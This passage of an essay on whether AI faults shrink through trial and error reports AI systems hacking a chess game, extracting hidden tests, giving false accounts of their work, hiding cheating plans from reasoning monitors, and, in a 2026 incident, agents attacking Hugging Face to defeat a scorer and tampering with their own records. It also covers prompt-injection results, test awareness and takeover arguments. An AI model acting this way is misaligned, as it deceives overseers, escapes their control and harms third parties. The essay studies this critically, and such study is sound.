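N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

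*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that Hoffmann's team built to test its results, and to two larger models. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D.

| Weights | Training tokens | Computation | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
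|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4 times | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.940 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 times | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

A hundred times as much computation removes 56 per cent of the error that size and data can affect. Removing 90 per cent would take about 400,000 times as much. The reliability growth curve is also a power law, and its returns would diminish this quickly if b were about 0.82. But that curve approaches zero failures, while the loss never falls below E. Reliability growth also comes from people finding and repairing particular faults, whereas a larger model can reduce its loss without anyone knowing which mistakes have gone.

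The 2022 constants were also flawed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the data term about 13 per cent too large for a typical dataset. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this second mistake.

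The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per weight. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla after getting similar answers from two other methods. As with Galileo's beam, the main practical advice was sound despite an error in the formula. The exponents matter more when developers plan much larger models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to weights proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the amount of computation. If C rises a hundredfold, the best ratio rises by about half under the 2022 exponents but falls by about a tenth under the corrected ones.

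An October review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still lists the rounded 2022 constants instead of the corrected ones. The formula itself may also be replaced. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that had lower errors than the existing formula in most of its tests, and about a third of the error when predicting larger models from one collection of training runs.

### When a lower average makes a fault worse

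Developers care about loss because models with a lower loss are usually better at useful tasks, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on those tasks. Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes examples collected through a public competition. In one, the model had to finish a famous phrase with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending instead. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the familiar ending, so learning that reduces the loss can make this fault worse.

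Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the competition's tasks, and on six of them performance fell with size and then rose again. This is probably because medium-sized models had learned to do an easier task that resembled the real one, while the largest could do the real one. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on all the tasks either recovered in this way or stayed level.

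*Inverse Scaling* predicted that models would keep getting more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan tested many models against these attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open model from Nvidia. The prediction was evidently wrong for some leading models. Developers have also trained models to resist these attacks, so the results do not show how model size alone would have affected their vulnerability.

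### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can add up. It multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction raises the score, for a total rise of about 246. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 4. A classifier can therefore do well on blurry or grainy pictures and still fail against a deliberate attack.

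The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Researchers have measured progress on the same collection of small pictures, with the same limit of 8 on each change. In 2017 Madry and colleagues trained a network that labelled about 45 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 per cent, roughly halving the error rate. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent as models and data grew, partly because some attacks changed a picture so much that people could not recognise the object either.

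This is unusually good evidence that the fault has shrunk, because the task stayed the same while the attacks became stronger. But it covers only one kind of alteration to tiny pictures, and an attacker could instead rotate an object or put a sticker on it.

### Fabricated facts

Language models have confidently stated invented facts since at least GPT-3. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this follows from how developers train and score them. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

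A model could still answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore favour one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points. Answering would then lose an average of 0.6 points at 60 per cent confidence and gain 0.2 at 80 per cent.

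OpenAI published an example alongside their paper, using a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer more often, not because it had learned more facts. It would rank second by correct answers.

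OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, assesses hallucination using cases that users had flagged. Such cases are useful for finding errors that bother people, but they cannot give an overall error rate or be compared directly with the earlier test. A model can also become better at admitting that it does not know a birthday and still give a false account of its own work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged instances of fabrication and cheating by a model it released in June.

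### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions back. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training models on human ratings can encourage sycophancy.

Excessive flattery returned even though its cause was known. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company thought a reward signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

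Further training can reduce sycophancy. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an automated agent that generated corrective training and lowered the rate of sycophantic answers. But no single test has a long series of results, so it is unclear whether sycophancy has declined from one model generation to the next. Sycophancy is also harder to remove than fabrication because many users like it, at least until a flattering answer leads them into a mistake.

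### Cheating on tasks

Systems trained by reinforcement learning have exploited flaws in their scoring for at least a decade. In 2016 OpenAI described a program for a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Language models began to do something similar once developers gave them computers to work on. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. In this test, at least, the fault grew between models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of its 123 runs, and the later o3 did so in 88 per cent, for example by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces.

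In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

There was so much cheating that METR could not reliably measure the model's ability. It estimates a time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

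| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The 95 per cent interval for the middle one ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported a sharp improvement in its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. However, the UK's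 AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Gray Swan's test can be used to compare developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. These results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

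| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

These models all came out in the second half of 2026, so the age of the technology cannot explain most of the differences. The low figures show that a model can be capable without cheating often, though not every developer has achieved this.

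### Ten faults reduced by automated researchers

Developers may now be able to quickly reduce faults that are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to propose and test corrective training for ten faults. These included flattery, hallucination, deception and reward hacking, each in a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

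Five copies of the automated researcher worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues scored it on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on each test, so it was zero if any test showed no improvement. One test was kept hidden from the automated researchers to check that a method didn't work only on the tests used to choose it.

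The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults improved the result on the hidden test. The gains also held in models up to 4.7 times the original size. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers' ideas. The automated researchers had an advantage in this comparison because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

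The faults shrank but did not disappear. The system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap for flattery in the runs Chen and colleagues used to study its design. As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check for lost abilities did not flag these drops because, with only 200 questions, it could not reliably detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points.

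Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where much cheating seems to originate. They did try a more realistic case, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

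The study is strong evidence that developers can quickly reduce a fault once they have several good tests for it. When the automated researchers worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Faults that appear only when an agent works for days take much longer to test, and developers cannot train against a fault that no test has revealed.

### A newer model that was worse

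OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model on 3 September 2026. Less than four weeks later, it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including false accounts of what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised without asking.

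These faults seem to have come with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also make the agent more willing to get past restrictions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to find the right balance.

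De Havilland gave the Comet thicker skin and rounder windows, and later aircraft kept both unless someone changed the drawings. But further training can change any of an AI model's weights, so the developer has to test for old faults again each time. In this case the tests caught the fault, and the company did not release the model to the public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did not fully solve the problem of honest reporting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when describing its work.

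### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Few of these results form a series like Barnett's. Palisade's chess game, METR's software tasks, OpenAI's test of authorised targets and Gray Swan's scenarios all measure some form of cheating, but a model could do well on one and badly on another. Developers also have a good reason to change tests, since a test becomes less useful once models have trained on similar material, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

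A newer model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an older model recognises half of its tests, always behaves well in those, and cheats on 10 per cent of other tasks. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 5 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent of tests but cheats on 30 per cent of other tasks, the measured rate would fall to 3 per cent even though cheating in real use had tripled.

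There are signs that faults in newer models are becoming harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested limited what its alignment results could show, and that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It found the obvious cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour.

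Most of the public evidence also comes from the developers. They have the best access to their models and sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2, but they choose the tests and what to report. Outside assessments are not always fully independent either. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first in its cheating test.

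A developer acting in good faith can also miss a serious fault. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had seen no warning of such severe misbehaviour in its tests before release. It has since added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them.

### Fault by fault

| Fault | Change | Strength of the evidence |
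|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Errors under attack roughly halved, 2017–24 | Good, but only for one type of attack on small pictures |
| Fabricated facts | Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds between two OpenAI models | Fair; much of the fall came from declining to answer |
| Flattery | No clear trend, and a relapse in 2025 | Weak; no test has followed it across generations |
| Cheating on tasks | Rose up to mid-2026, then fell sharply in some developers' models | Fair for behaviour in tests, weak for behaviour in use |

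Even the clearest decline here is small compared with aviation's 39-fold fall in the risk of death, but these faults have had much less time to shrink. Cheating has both risen and fallen faster than the other faults. Its recent fall would be more convincing if the same models also cheated less in ordinary work, where the tasks look less like tests. The closest check is OpenAI's simulation with its own programming tasks, in which cheating fell by about half, compared with a fall from 48 per cent to zero in the company's purpose-built test.

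## When trial and error cannot be relied on

The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues described could reduce a fault only once someone had a test for it. Some people who study AI safety think the most dangerous faults of advanced AI will be ones that no test or accident reveals in time. Others expect developers to correct AI gradually, much as engineers corrected boilers and airliners.

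### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that people who want to reduce the risk from advanced AI should work mainly on cases where trial and error fails. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth reasons that if this also works for alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, humanity will probably survive advanced AI. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that this process failed somewhere.

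This conclusion holds even if trial and error will probably work. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of working for AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if it works and 50 per cent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 11.6 per cent, and 86 per cent of that comes from the less likely case. An optimist could therefore accept Wentworth's reasoning. But research on faults that nobody can see also gets little feedback, so an hour of it may achieve less than an hour of work on visible faults.

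Wentworth describes several ways the loop could fail:

- Nobody sees the fault. An AI system might behave well only to deceive its developers, or its training might teach it to hide mistakes.
- Nobody knows what to look for. He imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator, which works exactly as promised. Its owner never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb.
- The harm takes decades to appear.
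- People measure the wrong thing. Experiments can reveal what persuades a voter to support a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would be good for the voter.
- The design has to be right first time, because the system's abilities increase suddenly.

Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can check its answer. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord who hears that an enemy's strange powder will explode. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge the claim, and he could test it only by following a dangerous procedure he does not understand.

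### Leaded petrol

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of delayed harm. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923. The United States banned it for road vehicles from the start of 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Wentworth argues that no laboratory trial could have exposed the problem, because the trial would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

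That is true of the slow damage from small doses, but people had some warning. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey plant. The additive's maker suspended sales the following year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, but it cautioned that wider use might create new dangers and asked for further study. The industry funded most of the research for the next four decades.

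American regulators ordered the first general cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, fifty years after leaded petrol went on sale, and removing it took another 23 years. Slow feedback probably explains much of the first period but less of the second, when the main obstacles were cost, industry opposition and the cars already on the road. The example therefore supports Wentworth's point about harm that appears late, but it also shows how long a correction can take after people recognise a fault.

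People eventually removed the lead. Wentworth worries that a slow harm could damage people's ability to respond to it. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and he suggests that something with a much stronger effect of that kind could spread before anyone dealt with it.

### Whether training on approval hides faults

Wentworth's most specific claim is that reinforcement learning from human feedback removes some of a model's faults and makes the rest harder to see. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. He compares this to a software executive paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also make the software fail silently. Training can hide faults even in a model that has no intention of deceiving anyone, because people overlook some kinds of mistake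 more often than others.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often. The increase was about 24 percentage points for questions on long passages and 18 for programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate at the tasks. People with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

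The same problem can arise when software gives the scores. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning such plans but kept cheating.

These experiments support Wentworth's general claim that training can hide a fault, but not his description of human feedback as uniquely harmful, since any scoring system with a blind spot can have this effect. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training, as Chen and colleagues did.

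### Learning before the critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that people must align the first dangerously capable system on their first attempt. Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed in 2022 but pointed out that researchers can still learn beforehand by creating small versions of a failure, testing methods for examining a network's internal workings, and seeing which remedies work. He thinks the larger danger is that nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they build more capable systems.

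Experiments of this kind help only if their results apply to the later system. A developer could improve its methods on test models for years and still have them fail on a model with new abilities. De Havilland's accepted way of proving a cabin's strength similarly failed on an aircraft that flew much higher.

The AI safety researcher Max Harms takes up Wentworth's list in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a roughly human-level AI system that is mostly corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Thousands of copies work together, people can read their reasoning, and specialists examine the network and set traps for it. Its training examples contain some mistakes, so it may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. Harms thinks a very careful team would probably fail to repair these flaws gradually, and he considers it reckless to try with a superintelligent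 system, but he does not think failure is certain.

He groups Wentworth's problems into three and makes a rough guess at the chance that each would be fatal: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility really is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

If each risk were ten percentage points higher, the chance of success would be about 5 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be about 20 per cent. Harms presents the figures as thinking aloud, so they mainly illustrate how several separate risks can together make success unlikely even when none is certain to be fatal.

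In the comments on the post, Wentworth objects that training rewards what a system writes or does, without acting directly on how it thinks. A system might find it easier to pretend to search its own mind for bad intentions than to actually search it. Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see whether a student understands, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation in words, and each success is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth replies that when people measure an easy substitute for something they cannot observe, they usually misunderstand how the two are related and would often do better to ignore the result.

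The Comet supports both of them. De Havilland's fatigue test gave false reassurance, and Farnborough found the fault with a better test, but only after two crashes.

### Gradual deployment and the steam engine

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades rather than at a sudden critical moment, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology and are especially slow to adopt it where mistakes could kill people. The slow pace would give people time to find faults while each failure was still limited. They recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, over policies that depend on predicting one particular catastrophe. They also expect people to control imperfect systems with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

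The argument applies best to AI that customers use. It applies less well to a model that its developer runs internally, because the model may have powerful tools before any customer adopts it. It would also apply less well if AI greatly accelerated the development of its own successors.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that if developers only had to train away easily detected faults, alignment would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and he would expect them to succeed. But steam engines took decades of failure to develop. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors had to make the idea practical. Earlier steam devices had not needed brakes, and the steam vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 had none. He allegedly drove it into a wall.

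Other inventors could learn from Cugnot's mistake, but even an easy technical problem can have a bad outcome if the first serious failure is irreversible. For example, a company's alignment methods might work on one model but fail on a far more capable successor because of a fault that a little experimenting would fix. If the successor can escape control before anyone finds the fault, the company may never get to experiment. A company afraid of losing a race might also skip safety work that it already knew how to do.

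### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of security problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step human direction. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, about 1,200 of these agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

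Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The table combines dates from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

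| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff notice agents misusing an internal system and block that access |
| May and June | Agents find other ways to reach the internet |
| Early July | The internal system breaks down and OpenAI rebuilds it, without its managers recognising the significance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
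| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports |
| September | Another research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood report further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems |

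Noticing the fault was the weakest step. OpenAI had seen related behaviour two months earlier, but it learned of the attack only after the victim announced it. The fault was detectable, however. The agents wrote out their plans in language people could read, and OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and its monitoring of the tests was inadequate. Better monitoring would probably have caught this fault, though it might not catch one that left no readable trace.

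Finding the cause took longer. Some early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce a passing answer for any task. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could stop it rejecting their answers as cheating. They also tampered with records of their own actions. Hiding the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed their main motive.

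Task difficulty also contributed. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security specialist who estimated that roughly 200 tasks were impossible. The hardest 22 per cent of tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the lack of a safe way to give up on such tasks among the causes.

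This tests Wentworth's idea that scoring encourages concealment, but the agents were hiding from software, not human raters. Their attempt also did not deceive the human investigators, who could read the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders had limited access to the evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the independent investigation, restricted it to one week of activity and gave three researchers six days on its premises. The investigation did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought was probably more important. The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They did not notice it lying to them, but according to Mother Jones' *We're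 now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they were not confident they would have detected it.

### Changes to the safeguards

OpenAI slowed some of its research after the attack. It tightened network restrictions, separated its test environments more thoroughly and increased its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It also promised to change its training, which would be needed to remove the tendency to cheat. Better containment is well worth having, but it is a workaround because it leaves that tendency in place. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

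Despite these changes, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain internet access. This time OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

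That is a much faster response than in July, but outsiders have not confirmed that the fixes are adequate. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings in October.

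Corrections also have to spread between companies. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but reporting such incidents was still voluntary in the United States, so other companies could keep useful lessons to themselves. In a report published in May, METR had already documented 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour by agents from major developers. It wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

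Even after developers fix a flaw, the repair can fail to reach users. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security risk. But they had not released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one until OpenAI reported the danger.

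People drew very different conclusions from the July incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she was unsure whether there would be another warning. Engadget saw a failure of safeguards in a research setting, not a sign that AI was about to take control. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the danger lies more in how much freedom people give a model to act than in the model itself.

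The record gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because Hugging Face survived the attack and many of the remedies were ordinary security measures. But the fact that customers adopt AI gradually offered no protection, since the agents were still inside OpenAI. The incident also could not test the most serious part of Wentworth's argument, which concerns failures that people never see or cannot recover from.

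### Values that could last for millions of years

A technology can also make faults in a society harder to correct. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could allow institutions to pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper uses "lock-in" more broadly than the economists who study keyboards and railways. It considers a feature of the future locked in once the range of likely outcomes has become much smaller. This can be the case even when the people or machines in charge are able to change the feature, if their goals never lead them to do so.

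Such an institution would first need to store its goals without errors. Suppose that each bit in a digital record has a one-in-a-million chance of changing every year. After a million years, about 63 per cent of the bits in a single copy would have changed at least once. But if the institution kept seven copies and restored each bit to the majority value every year, the chance of corrupting even one bit of a trillion-bit record over that time would be only about 1 in 30,000. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the institution would need to keep the copies in different places.

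It would then have to keep its AI systems following those goals as they learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unchanged copy of the original system to judge unfamiliar cases, or asking many copies and taking the majority view. A very cautious institution could even forbid lines of philosophical thought that might change its values. Finally, it would need enough military and economic power to stop rivals. Backups and energy sources that did not depend on sunlight would help it survive natural disasters.

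Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep their goals. They put at least a 20 per cent probability on a society being able to remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. These claims are about what would be possible, not what people will do. They also assume that developers could solve alignment given enough time and effort. The same backups and checks would also preserve any mistake an institution made when it first specified its goals.

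The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely to begin this century. People have usually lost control of the future because they died, their successors had different values, or rivals and new inventions upset their plans. AI might remove many of these causes of change. Leaders could live indefinitely or copy their minds, and people could design new beings that shared their values. One country might also become too powerful for outsiders to challenge. If groups settled distant, easily defended star systems, the first division of territory could last too.

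A regime could start with temporary power and make it permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The argument depends on each term making the regime more secure in the next. If a regime had a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first term, and that risk halved with each new term, its chance of never falling would be about 81 per cent. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000.

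### Whether early effects wash out

The opposing view is that the effects of present choices will fade, or "wash out", given enough time. Many historical examples support this. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Longer lives might not change this much. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

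MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while but still comes to rest. He also sees a problem for the view that only human extinction has lasting effects. If AI took over, it would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who considers that bad for the distant future is already judging one lasting civilisation to be better than another. That makes it harder for them to insist that nobody can make such judgements about different human futures.

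Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Neither he nor Finnveden and colleagues can test these estimates, because no society has had the technology they describe. The historical record supports the sceptics, but it covers only societies whose leaders aged, died and had to rely on other people to carry out their orders.

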